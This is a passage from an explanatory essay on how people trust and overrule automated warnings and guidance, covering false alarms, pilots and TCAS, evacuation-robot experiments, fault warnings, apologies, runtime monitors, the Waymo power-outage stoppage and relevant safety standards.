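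The county cancelled the message and sent a clarification, but another false warning went out the next day. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) describes several erroneous countywide warnings over the two days, and panic as far away as Long Beach and San Pedro. Officials were confused too, according to emails described in Kofsky's *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused* (2025). The reports of panic are good evidence that many people took the first warning seriously, but we can't tell from them how many left home or how many ignored the next alert.

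It was reasonable to take the first alert seriously. Following its instructions to gather family, pets and supplies and be ready to leave was a small inconvenience compared with being caught in a fire. But recipients couldn't tell from the message whether it was meant for them. If it had named West Hills, a resident of Long Beach could have seen the mistake at once. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure* reports that the inquiry recommended including specific areas and timestamps in future alerts.

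### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Garcia's office warned that the public's trust was at stake. A common fear is that after several false alarms, people will ignore the next real one. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because about 75 percent of those issued in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

That study, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and compared their answers with the false-alarm records of the counties where they lived. According to a summary by START, a university research consortium, neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Respondents' estimates of the false-alarm rate didn't correlate with the actual rate,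 and they tended to think warnings were more accurate than they were.

Data on deaths and injuries support a different answer. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties across areas of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that in an area where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would on average kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more. For a tornado that would otherwise have killed ten people, that is one to three more deaths.

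Casualty data have one advantage over surveys, in which people may say they took shelter when they didn't. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as housing or how hard their storms are to forecast, and a regression can adjust only for differences researchers have measured. The casualty study also has no direct data on whether people ignored sirens.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) offer a way to reconcile the results. In their regional survey, people who thought warnings were accurate trusted the National Weather Service more, and people who trusted it more were more likely to say they would act on a warning. False alarms could therefore make people less likely to act on warnings by damaging trust, but only if people notice and remember them. Lim and colleagues' respondents mostly hadn't noticed how often their local warnings were wrong, which might explain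 why the effect is hard to find in surveys.

The evidence suggests that false alarms do some harm, perhaps enough to cause deaths, but they come nowhere near causing the total loss of belief described in the story. People may also be right to keep responding. Suppose one tornado warning in four is real, and a real tornado hits one in 100 homes in the warned area. A household then has a 1 in 400 chance of a direct hit, which is high enough to justify spending half an hour in the basement.

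The false evacuation warning in Los Angeles County could reduce people's response to later alerts more than the tornado studies suggest. A tornado warning usually comes with a threatening storm, so people may see a false one as a near miss. Many people in Long Beach got an evacuation warning with no fire near them, and then heard that it was a computer error. They might reasonably forgive a forecaster for being cautious but not a county for sending the message to the wrong people. But nobody has shown that they responded less to later alerts, and we can't infer it from the tornado studies.

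Warnings might also work better if they stated how likely the danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and follow bad-weather warnings that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Someone told there is a 30 percent chance of ice has less reason to feel deceived when the road stays dry.

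### Pilots disobey too

Trained pilots often don't follow a machine's instructions, even when a rule requires it. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours to check pilots' responses to TCAS advisories. They classified only 38 percent of the advisories as followed. In 58 percent, the pilots made no adequate response or flew in the opposite direction. Some were just slow, and the results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

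Pilots report fewer failures. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that 3,800 surveyed pilots said they had not followed 15 percent of advisories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a late or weak response can count as a failure in radar data even when the pilot remembers obeying.

In that survey, pilots who did not follow an advisory most often said they had seen the other aircraft, a reason given in 45 percent of cases. That can be a good reason, but IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see is the one on the TCAS display.

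Everyone in the main Georgia Tech experiment followed the robot, but this doesn't show that the public is naturally more obedient than pilots. Pilots can usually check TCAS against a controller, a window, a display and years of experience, and they overrule it when one of these seems better. Someone who encounters a machine once, in an emergency, has little to compare it with, so their obedience is weak evidence of how good the machine is.

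Training also lets pilots practise with false alarms and real ones, learn afterwards which were which, and adjust. The EUROCONTROL and IATA survey recommends simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that pilots aren't told about in advance. A visitor who follows a robot through a fire can't easily get this kind of practice, and may never find out whether the robot's route was the best one.

### What accident investigations leave out

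Investigators write their longest reports about flights that end in disaster. These reports are useful for learning how a failure happened, but they are a poor guide to how often obeying or overruling a machine works.

Suppose that a machine and a controller contradict each other on 1,000 flights. On 900, the crew obeys the machine, and 1 percent of those flights end in a collision. On the other 100, the crew obeys the controller, and 5 percent do. The accident files would then contain nine crews who obeyed the machine and five who didn't. Anyone who read only those files might conclude that obeying the machine was the more dangerous choice, when it was five times safer. (These numbers are invented.)

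Some real cases show what the files leave out. Learmount describes a Boeing 767 pilot who ignored a "descend" advisory and climbed on a controller's instruction while an approaching Airbus also climbed, as its own TCAS advised. This was the same mistake as at Überlingen, with the directions reversed, but the aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. The radar study is more useful because it also counts encounters in which nothing went wrong. Even so, FlightGlobal reports that cases where a poor response greatly reduced the separation were too rare for the researchers to draw statistically significant conclusions.

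Successful overrides can disappear in the same way. The Lion Air aircraft had also had problems on an earlier flight, but that crew landed it, and the next crew needed to know how they had coped. AVweb reports that poor documentation of those problems contributed to the aircraft taking off again when it wasn't fit to fly.

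## How should a failing machine warn the people relying on it?

Most people may still follow a robot that admits to a mistake, as nearly three in five did at Merced. At Georgia Tech, only errors during the emergency itself discouraged anyone from following the robot. But *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological study of reliance on robots, notes that some people followed the robot there even after realising that it was going the wrong way.

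An admission like "I got lost earlier" doesn't tell an evacuee whether the robot is lost now or where she should go instead. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) cites earlier work in which a good warning attracts attention, conveys knowledge and enables people to comply. A robot must also detect its own fault, whereas someone who paints a warning sign already knows the hazard. The robot then has to get the warning noticed in smoke and noise, make clear what is unreliable, and name a safer action.

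### Most fault warnings could be false

A robot can detect some faults by comparing two measurements of the same thing. If its wheels have turned far enough to cover ten metres but its lidar still shows the same wall two metres ahead, it has probably slipped or lost its position. Designers must decide how large a mismatch should trigger a warning. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms.

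Suppose a hospital maintains its robots well, so only 2 percent are faulty when a fire starts. A monitor flags 95 percent of the faulty robots but also 5 percent of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, as are those in the calculations that follow. Out of 1,000 robots, the monitor flags 19 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 19 of the 68 warnings, or about 28 percent, are correct.

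Although the monitor is rarely wrong about a given robot, most of its warnings are false because sound robots greatly outnumber faulty ones. The absence of a warning is much more reliable, since only one of the 932 robots that the monitor doesn't flag is faulty.

A visitor should stop following a robot that gives a warning only if she has a better alternative. In the earlier worked example, a sound robot gave correct directions 98 percent of the time and a faulty one 40 percent. At those rates, a robot that gives a warning is still right about 82 percent of the time. If she knows an exit that has an 80 percent chance of being safe, she should follow the robot anyway, because its directions are slightly more likely to be right.

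A stricter threshold would make the warning more useful to her:

| Monitor setting | Faulty robots flagged, of 20 | Sound robots flagged, of 980 | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 95%, 5% false alarms) | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Strict (catches 80%, 1% false alarms) | 16 | About 10 | 62% |

Leaving a faulty robot for the known exit improves her chances by 40 percentage points, and leaving a sound one worsens them by 18. Following a warning to leave is therefore worthwhile only if more than 18/(18 + 40), or 31 percent, of warnings are true. The share of true warnings is just below 31 percent at the sensitive setting and well above it at the strict one, even though the strict setting misses four faulty robots instead of one.

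The best warning threshold depends on a person's alternative to the robot, so no single threshold suits everyone in the building. If the exit has a 95 percent chance of being safe, she loses very little by abandoning a sound robot, and the sensitive setting becomes slightly better. If she has only a stranger's guess, with a 30 percent chance of being right, even a robot that is certainly faulty is a better guide.

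Fire also changes the calculation, because heat and smoke damage sensors. If 20 percent of robots were faulty during a fire, 83 percent of the sensitive monitor's warnings would be true. That assumes smoke doesn't make the monitor less accurate. If smoke raised its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent, only 54 percent of its warnings would be true. Designers can't learn which figure is closer to the truth from tests on an ordinary day.

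### Getting people to notice

People miss messages even when they are at home and not in a real emergency. In the 2015 browser experiment on trust repair, Robinette and colleagues later asked participants to pick out the robot's message from a list. About 300 of the 450 participants had been shown a message, and 131 of them failed to identify it, so roughly four in ten had missed or forgotten it.

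Okamura and Yamada's experiment compared several ways of getting people's attention. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road automatically or check a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time at first, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50 percent. People who checked the photographs themselves during the storm were right 86 percent of the time, so participants relying on the drone should have switched.

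A gauge on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. Some participants had only this gauge, while the others also got a cue if they chose the automatic inspection during the storm after choosing it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

| Cue | Manual checks in good weather | Manual checks in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the gauge | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
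| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |

People with only the gauge barely changed their behaviour, and the small increase could be due to chance. The written message worked best, and it was the only cue that clearly worked better than the gauge alone during the storm. Okamura and Yamada think the word "choice" may have reminded people that they had an alternative, and that the sounds of the drone and the thunder may have masked the tone. A fire alarm could also mask a robot's beep, and smoke would make its text hard to read, so the robot probably needs to give the same message by voice and by light.

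The group with the written message was right about 72 percent of the time in the storm, compared with 60 percent for the group without a cue. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is about what one would expect from the extra manual checks, so the study was probably too small to confirm a real improvement. It analysed 116 people in five groups, leaving out another 78 who had steered the drone off course and run out of time.

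Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that their result conflicts with earlier studies, in which continuously updated confidence information helped people judge a machine. They suggest that their participants might have learned to use the gauge if the task had lasted longer, but an evacuee is unlikely to have that much time. Constant displays also take effort to watch, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* gives this as one reason for the interest in systems that show confidence information selectively.

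### Saying which advice to doubt

When the Georgia Tech Research Institute announced the 2016 evacuation results, it said the researchers hoped to learn how robots might indicate how much people should trust them. A general label such as "70 percent reliable" would be a start, but it wouldn't help a visitor decide whether to take a particular turn.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested a more specific signal in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. Their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model defines trust as a person's confidence that she can predict when a machine will fail. On this model, a humanlike face or voice improves reliance on a machine only if it helps people predict its failures.

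In the experiment, 93 students classified 96 ships, seen through a simulated periscope, by type and direction of travel. A computer adviser called SAM was right about half of them. It spoke in a monotone, with a tone that rose and fell at random, or with a rising tone on whichever part of its answer was wrong. Students accepted its advice or entered their own answer, then learned whether they were right.

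The researchers used a measure called *d′* to score how well students told good advice from bad. A student who accepts both equally often scores zero. Students who heard the informative tone averaged 4.54, compared with 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random tone. A student who rejects good advice as often as they accept bad advice would judge about 85 percent of the advice correctly at a score of 2.06 and about 99 percent at 4.54. Whether SAM had a humanlike face or a camera lens made no difference.

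These scores are good partly because the tone was never wrong and the students had practised telling the two tones apart. Someone in a burning corridor would have to interpret a robot's change of tone without practice, so plain words would be safer.

SAM's high failure rate also made its warnings easier to believe. Half of its advice was bad, so 95 percent of its warnings would have been true even if its tone had been as imperfect as the hospital's monitor. When the same monitor is used on the hospital's mostly sound robots, its warnings are true 28 percent of the time. Okamura and Yamada's drone was also right only half the time during the storm, so neither experiment shows how people respond to warnings from a machine that seldom fails.

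Both also relied on the researchers knowing when the machine was unreliable. A robot with an outdated map may assign high confidence to a route that no longer exists, and displaying that confidence would make the fault harder to spot. The robot needs to show how old its information is. "I last checked this corridor ten minutes ago" is a better warning than a high confidence score calculated from the same outdated data.

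### Naming a safer action

Okamura and Yamada's participants had a button for manual inspection, but an evacuee who hears that her robot is unreliable may have no obvious alternative. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may delay leaving while they wait for a robot, and two participants at Georgia Tech waited beside one that couldn't help them. If the robot says only "Navigation fault", she might stand in the smoke until it recovers. "Don't follow me and don't wait for me. Follow the green exit signs" tells her what to do instead.

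The safer action mustn't depend on the part that has failed. If the robot has confused two floors, it will be just as wrong about the nearest exit as about the route it was taking. It can still direct people to fixed exit signs, which don't depend on its map, provided smoke hasn't hidden them and nobody has blocked the exits.

Short messages about the exit can persuade people. In the crowd simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, 22 percent of people followed the flawed robot when it simply invited them to, 32 percent when it added that it was an emergency robot, and 44 percent when it claimed to know the closest exit. These messages all encouraged people to follow the robot, but a message about a better exit elsewhere might be just as effective at persuading them to leave it. Researchers could test this by having the robot tell half of the participants, partway through the evacuation, to leave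 it and follow the signs.

### When an apology makes things worse

Trust repair, unlike a warning, aims to get people to rely on the machine again. In Robinette and colleagues' timing experiment, promising straight after the detour to be a better guide "next time" had little effect, but promising during the emergency to be a better guide "this time" won people back. The researchers suspect that "next time" sounds hollow because it may never come. An empty speech bubble during the emergency made no clear difference, so the words seem to have mattered more than the attention the bubble drew. The timing effect is well supported only for the promise, as the difference between an early and a late apology could be due to chance.

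Earlier work on timing advised that robots save an apology until the next time a person has to decide whether to trust them. A faulty robot would then be most persuasive when following it could do the most harm. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018), which followed up that work, noted that people have a dangerous tendency to trust robots beyond the robots' abilities.

In the worked example, the robot's directions have a 65 percent chance of being correct after one wrong turn, and an apology that every robot gives after every error doesn't change that. In the browser office, a message during the emergency raised the share of people who followed the robot from 24 percent to roughly 71 percent. If the apology had the same effect on 100 visitors who all knew an exit that was 80 percent likely to be safe, about 47 more of them would follow the robot instead, and about seven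 more people would end up on an unsafe route.

If those visitors had only a stranger's guess, with a 30 percent chance of being right, the same apology would put about 16 more of them on a safe route. But any benefit is luck, because the apology contains no information about which situation they are in.

More recent studies of apologies mostly measure how people feel about the robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a small wall and counted the bricks in storage. After the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the delivery task, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology. The apology recovered 44 percent of the lost trust in that task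 and 38 percent in the counting task.

Everyone saw the apology, so we can't tell how much trust would have returned without it. After the apology for the failed delivery, scores for warmth and interaction returned to the high 70s, but competence scores only reached the low 60s. Participants liked the robot again without fully believing that it could do the job, which was sensible because it had apologized without fixing the problem. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, this apology lowered trust further.

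*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) reports a more worrying result. A small humanoid robot answered ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, and deliberately got some wrong. It apologised after each error and sometimes corrected it. Afterwards, 84 percent of participants said its acknowledgement of errors had increased their trust, and 84 percent said they would recommend robots for high-stakes work.

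Those participants had just watched a robot fail at simple trivia, so they had no good reason to recommend robots for anything dangerous. The study reports 94 participants, but several of its percentages are impossible with 94 people and fit 31 exactly, so they may describe a smaller group. The study also did not include, for comparison, a robot that made the same errors without apologising. What people say they would recommend does not reliably predict whether they would follow a robot through smoke.

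An apology can raise people's opinion of a robot even when it does nothing to fix the mistake. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), two robots each made a mistake and tried to correct it, but only one apologised and expressed regret. Participants rated that robot well above the silent one, probably because of what it communicated, since both had attempted a repair. The researchers suggest that its behaviour may have led some people to think it more capable. An evacuee needs the repair more than the apology, so a lost robot should stop, scan the corridor and confirm its position before asking anyone to follow it again.

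Naderi and colleagues contrast trust repair with trust dampening, which means using messages about a machine's limits to stop people relying on it too much. The written message in the drone experiment was a dampening message, and it changed what people did. Dampening needn't lower people's overall opinion of a machine. In the ship experiment, students rated SAM as more trustworthy when its tone revealed its errors than when it spoke in a monotone, even though the informative tone helped them reject its bad advice.

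Penn State's *No Time to Explain*, a project with US government funding until May 2027, aims to apply this idea to evacuations. Its robots would detect when someone was trusting them too much and respond with commands or explanations. Recognising that a person is following closely is probably easier than recognising that they shouldn't be, which again requires the robot to detect its own faults.

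### A warning that stopped as the danger grew

Air France flight 447 shows how a warning can mislead people by stopping. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

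The stall warning depended on sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. When the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, the software treated the angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning. The aircraft was falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped below this limit. Later, a pilot pushed the nose down, which was the correct way to begin a recovery. The measured speed rose, the software accepted the angle readings again, and the warning came back. A pilot who judged by the sound alone would have concluded that pushing forward was causing the stall.

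This reversal can't explain the whole accident, because the crew hadn't responded correctly during the 54 seconds of continuous warning either. In its 2012 final report, the French investigation agency BEA suggested several possible reasons, including that the pilots might have dismissed some brief earlier warnings as false and that they had no visual display to confirm that the aircraft was close to stalling. The BEA also recommended a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

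An evacuation robot could have the same flaw if its software discards any temperature above 150°C as a sensor error and its warning light goes out when there is no valid reading. The light would go out as a visitor approached the fire and come back on as she retreated. To avoid this, the robot should have separate signals for "fire", "no fire" and "can't tell", and keep the warning on until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed.

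### Who should hear about the fault?

Fire-alarm systems already treat a loss of information as a fault. In a common design, the control panel sends a small current along the alarm wiring to a resistor at the far end. If a wire breaks, the current stops, and the panel lights a yellow lamp and sounds a buzzer. This warning, called a trouble signal, has to be distinct from the evacuation alarm. The US fire-alarm code, NFPA 72, allows up to 200 seconds for the signal to appear. If staff silence the buzzer but don't repair the fault, the buzzer has to sound again within 24 hours.

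Robots could use the same principle by sending a staff console a message every second with their battery level, estimated position and the age of their map. If the messages stopped, the console would show a trouble signal, so staff would be warned even if the robot's computer had crashed. But like the current in the wire, the messages would reveal only the kinds of fault they were designed to show. A robot could report that its battery and sensors were fine while leading people towards a door that someone had chained shut.

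On an ordinary day, only staff need this signal. They can use the sensitive threshold, since checking 68 robots to find 19 faulty ones is tedious but safe. Visitors can't repair a robot, and if they regularly saw trouble messages, they would learn that its warnings usually mean nothing.

During a fire, a signal that reaches only staff isn't enough, because the person at the console may have left the building and a visitor can walk a long way in the wrong direction in 200 seconds. Visitors need to be told about a fault if it affects their route, but they wouldn't know what a yellow lamp meant, and a warning that was usually false could make them abandon a good guide.

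Two thresholds would probably work best. The robot would report any suspected fault to staff, but warn evacuees only when a second check, using different sensors, also found a problem. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, about 88 percent of the warnings to evacuees would be true, and the robots would still catch 18 of the 20 faults. But dense smoke could cause errors in both checks at once, so the real percentage would be lower.

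## Who should be able to stop the machine, and what should replace it?

A robot that detects a fault should warn people and also enter a safe state, which is the condition engineers design a system to switch to when something goes wrong. An evacuation robot could stop, continue with fewer functions, or hand over to a person or to something simpler, such as fixed exit signs, but none of these options is safe in every fire.

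### Stopping in a corridor

A factory robot arm endangers people mainly by moving. If a sensor detects somebody inside its fence, the controller brakes the arm and cuts its power, and the danger is over almost at once. The factory loses some production and little else.

An evacuation robot endangers people mainly by leading them the wrong way. Stopping the robot keeps it from leading them any further but leaves them in the smoke, possibly several corridors from any exit they know. Some may wait beside the robot.

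A stopped robot can also block the way. According to *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, the industry's default is for robots to freeze when they meet a crowd, which is safe for a single robot but obstructs people when several do it in a narrow corridor. The study's virtual corridor was 2.2 metres wide, and its robots measured 55 by 40 centimetres. If one stopped in the middle, facing along the corridor, it would leave 90 centimetres on either side, enough for a person to walk past but not for a hospital bed about a metre wide. If it pulled over to the wall, it would leave 1.8 metres, enough for the bed to pass.

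The University of Bristol researchers used this corridor to test what robots should do when people need to get past. Each of the 56 participants did four trials, in which a fire alarm sent them out of a virtual hotel room and past four robots. The robots behaved differently in each trial. For half of the participants, the corridor had niches in the walls, each big enough for one robot. All participants then ranked the four behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

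| Behaviour | What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Pulled over to the walls, or into niches if there were any | 1.29 |
| Line escape | Kept moving along the walls | 2.25 |
| Freeze | Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Shortest path | Drove down the middle towards the exit | 3.55 |

When the robots hid in niches, participants' closest distance to a robot was 1.66 metres, compared with 0.81 metres when the robots could only pull over to the walls, and participants felt calmer. When robots drove past empty niches along the walls, people felt more delayed than in the corridor without niches, although their recorded movements showed no difference. The researchers suspect that people expect a robot to use an obvious space, but did not measure this.

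The study is good evidence that people dislike frozen robots, but weaker evidence about how much frozen robots would slow an evacuation. Each participant was alone with the robots, and driving along the walls might be more useful in a crowd. The participants were also young adults recruited at two universities, and they were playing a game.

These robots were only in people's way, but a guide robot has people following it. If it pulls into a niche, they may think the niche is the way out. It should therefore cancel its directions and give people time to stop following it before it moves aside.

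### Doing less, or asking for help

Reduced function is often better than a complete stop. A robot with a broken wheel can still point to the exit if it knows its own position. A robot that has lost its position shouldn't point anywhere, but it can still light the floor or relay a firefighter's voice. Any function that continues, like any warning, mustn't depend on the part that has failed.

Handing over to a person works only if a person is free, and many machines can need help at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut affected up to 130,000 customers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in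 the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they can also request a "confirmation check" before they cross. Waymo said it received more of these requests than it could handle (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The company told its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to their depots in waves. It suspended the service on Saturday evening, and Mission Local (2025) reports that the cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon.

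This account comes from Waymo. So does the claim, reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many times they got stuck. But if the claim is right, the cars could usually follow the four-way rule without help, and a check intended to make them safer left some of them blocking the road.

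The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose one remote operator looks after 30 robots and needs 20 seconds to answer each request. (These numbers and those in the calculations that follow are hypothetical.) If every robot sends one request an hour, the operator has ten minutes of work an hour. If a fire alarm makes all 30 robots send their requests at once, the operator has the same amount of work, but the last robot waits ten minutes for an answer.

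Hiring more operators would shorten the queue but wouldn't help if the connection failed. Mobile networks also went down during the San Francisco power cut, according to Axios, which warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders in an earthquake or fire. A robot that asks for help therefore needs a fallback that works without a reply. For example, if no one answers within five seconds, it could direct people to the exit signs and move to the side.

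Waymo responded by updating its software so that its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but it also leaves fewer checks to catch a car's mistakes.

### An independent check on the route

A robot can hand over to exit signs much faster than to a person, but something has to trigger the handover. One option is a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler system that checks the main system's output as it runs. The monitor only has to recognise a bad route, which takes less software and is easier to test than finding the best one.

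For an evacuation robot, the monitor could work like this:

1. The robot's planner chooses a route and sends the monitor a list of the corridors and doors on it, before the robot moves or points.
2. The monitor runs on its own computer and battery. It gets data directly from the fire-alarm panel, including which detectors are in alarm and which have stopped reporting.
3. It determines the robot's position by reading tags fixed to the walls, instead of using the robot's own estimate.
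4. It approves the route if the route starts at that position, ends at an approved exit, and avoids every zone where a detector is in alarm or silent.
5. Each approval expires after five seconds, so the monitor has to keep repeating the check. If the monitor crashes, the approval lapses.
6. When there is no valid approval, a switch that the planner can't control cuts power to the robot's arrow. The robot sends people to the fixed exit signs, alerts staff and moves out of the way.

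The arrow should stay off until staff restore it. Otherwise, it could switch on and off as smoke drifted past a detector, and people would keep changing direction.

The monitor should also ignore whether a route is the shortest. A monitor that accepted only routes to the nearest exit would reject the longer but safer routes that NIST's Safe Step model recommends.

Fixed exit signs have batteries that keep them lit in a power cut, but they always point the same way, even towards a fire. Suppose they lead people to safety in 85 percent of fires, while the robot chooses a safe route in 95 percent. Suppose also that the monitor rejects 90 percent of the robot's unsafe routes and 4 percent of its safe ones.

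Out of 1,000 fires, the monitor would reject 45 of the 50 unsafe routes and 38 of the 950 safe ones. In those 83 fires, following the robot would work 38 times and following the signs about 71 times. With the monitor, people would get a safe route in about 983 fires instead of 950, even though nearly half of its rejections would be mistakes.

This assumes the signs work as well in those 83 fires as in any others, but a fire that has reached the robot's route may have reached the signposted one too. If the signs worked in fewer than about 46 percent of those fires, people would do better without the monitor.

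### Faults the monitor would miss

The example also assumes that the monitor doesn't share the robot's faults. Suppose half of the robot's unsafe routes come from something that also misleads the monitor. The monitor would then reject only about 23 of the 50 unsafe routes, and people would get a safe route in about 963 fires instead of 983, so more than half of the benefit would be lost.

The most obvious shared fault is a wrong floor plan. If both systems have a plan that shows an exit as open, but somebody has chained it shut, the monitor will approve a route through it every time. A sensor on the door would help, and so would a member of staff who checks the doors every morning. Giving the monitor its own copy of the plan doesn't help if both copies come from the same file.

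Shared sensors cause a similar problem. If the planner and the monitor both rely on the alarm panel and a detector wrongly reports clean air, both will be wrong about the air. Step 4 catches detectors that go silent, but not ones that keep sending a normal reading. Connecting a heat sensor on the robot directly to the monitor would give it an independent check, at least for hazards close to the robot.

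Designers can also build the same mistake into both systems. If one team writes the software for both and wrongly assumes that a certain stairwell leads outside, the separate computers and batteries make no difference. Somebody else should therefore write the monitor, or at least draw up its list of approved exits.

Fire alarm data never show other hazards, such as debris, a dangerous crowd at a door, or an active shooter like the one in the Merced experiments. The data also arrive late. If a detector goes off 30 seconds after smoke enters a corridor, a group walking at one metre per second could cover all 30 metres of the Bristol corridor before the monitor reacted.

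The planner may choose the right route while the robot's arm points the wrong way. A monitor that checks only the list of corridors and doors would approve the route. To catch the error, it would also need to measure where the arm is pointing.

### What the standards require

The international standard for stop buttons is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015). It applies to all machines except those that people hold or operate by hand and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Stopping an evacuation robot reduces the risk if it is pinning someone against a wall, but may not if it is leading a group out of thick smoke. The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

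The standard that comes closest to covering evacuation robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which ISO last confirmed in 2020. It focuses on robots that serve, physically assist or carry people, so it does not obviously apply to robots that guide evacuations. But it has sections on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and from localisation and navigation errors, either of which could send people into a fire.

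ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the replacement for its 2014 standard, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It covers robots in commercial as well as personal use. A 2024 draft also has a section on moving a robot in an emergency, which the 2014 standard lacks. That matters for evacuation because a robot that has stopped correctly can still block a corridor if nobody can push it aside.

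IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and engineers in many industries base more specific standards on it. The 2010 edition is still current. The final vote on the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closes on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

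Under IEC 61508, engineers identify hazards, estimate the risks, specify functions that reduce them, and give each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as evacuation guidance, level 1 allows failure in 1 to 10 percent of uses, and level 4 allows it in at most 0.01 percent. The sound robot in the earlier worked example gave wrong directions 2 percent of the time, which would be within level 1.

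That comparison makes the robot look better than it should, however, because the percentages cover only random hardware failures. No one can calculate the probability that a designer has misunderstood the building. For such mistakes, the standard relies on rules about how engineers develop, check and maintain a system.

Wrong directions get this treatment only if somebody lists them as a hazard. If the hazard analysis considers only collisions, it will assign an integrity level to the robot's brakes but not to its arrow. IEC's draft of the new edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence and human factors, but it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers engineers elsewhere for further guidance. Another part of the new edition introduces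 requirements on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several systems at once. These requirements are relevant to a monitor that shares the robot's sensors.

The new robot standard leaves a similar gap. ISO says the standard's requirements are based on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, but a robot can lead someone to a locked door without touching her. None of the three standards mentions evacuation guidance in its scope. A manufacturer could follow all three and still have to decide how often the robot may give a wrong direction and what should replace it when it does.

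### Who can overrule the robot?

A person might notice a hazard the monitor missed. But people also overrule machines that are working properly, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen. Evacuees, building staff, remote operators and the fire commander differ in what they know and in how much harm they could do by overruling a robot that is working properly.

| Who | What they know | How soon they can act | Likely misuse | Effect of overruling a sound robot |
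|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuee | What is in front of them, but often not the building | Immediately | Pranks, panic | Other people lose a good guide |
| Building staff | The building, including doors that are locked today | In seconds, if they are nearby | Switching off a robot because it is a nuisance | One area loses a good guide |
| Remote operator | Whatever the cameras and sensors send | In seconds, or minutes if many robots need help | An intruder using the controls | One or more robots give worse directions |
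| Fire commander | Reports from crews and the alarm panel | After arriving, usually some minutes into the fire | Unlikely | The whole building gets worse directions |

Anyone can refuse to follow a robot, but pressing its stop button affects everyone else too. Suppose 100 people pass a working robot, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of switching it off through panic, mischief or a mistaken belief that it is broken. The chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

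A robot still needs a stop button that everyone can reach, because it might be crushing someone. This button should stop only the wheels, and a separate control should cancel the directions the robot gives people. Once stopped, the robot can act as a sign, with its arrow lit for as long as the monitor approves the route.

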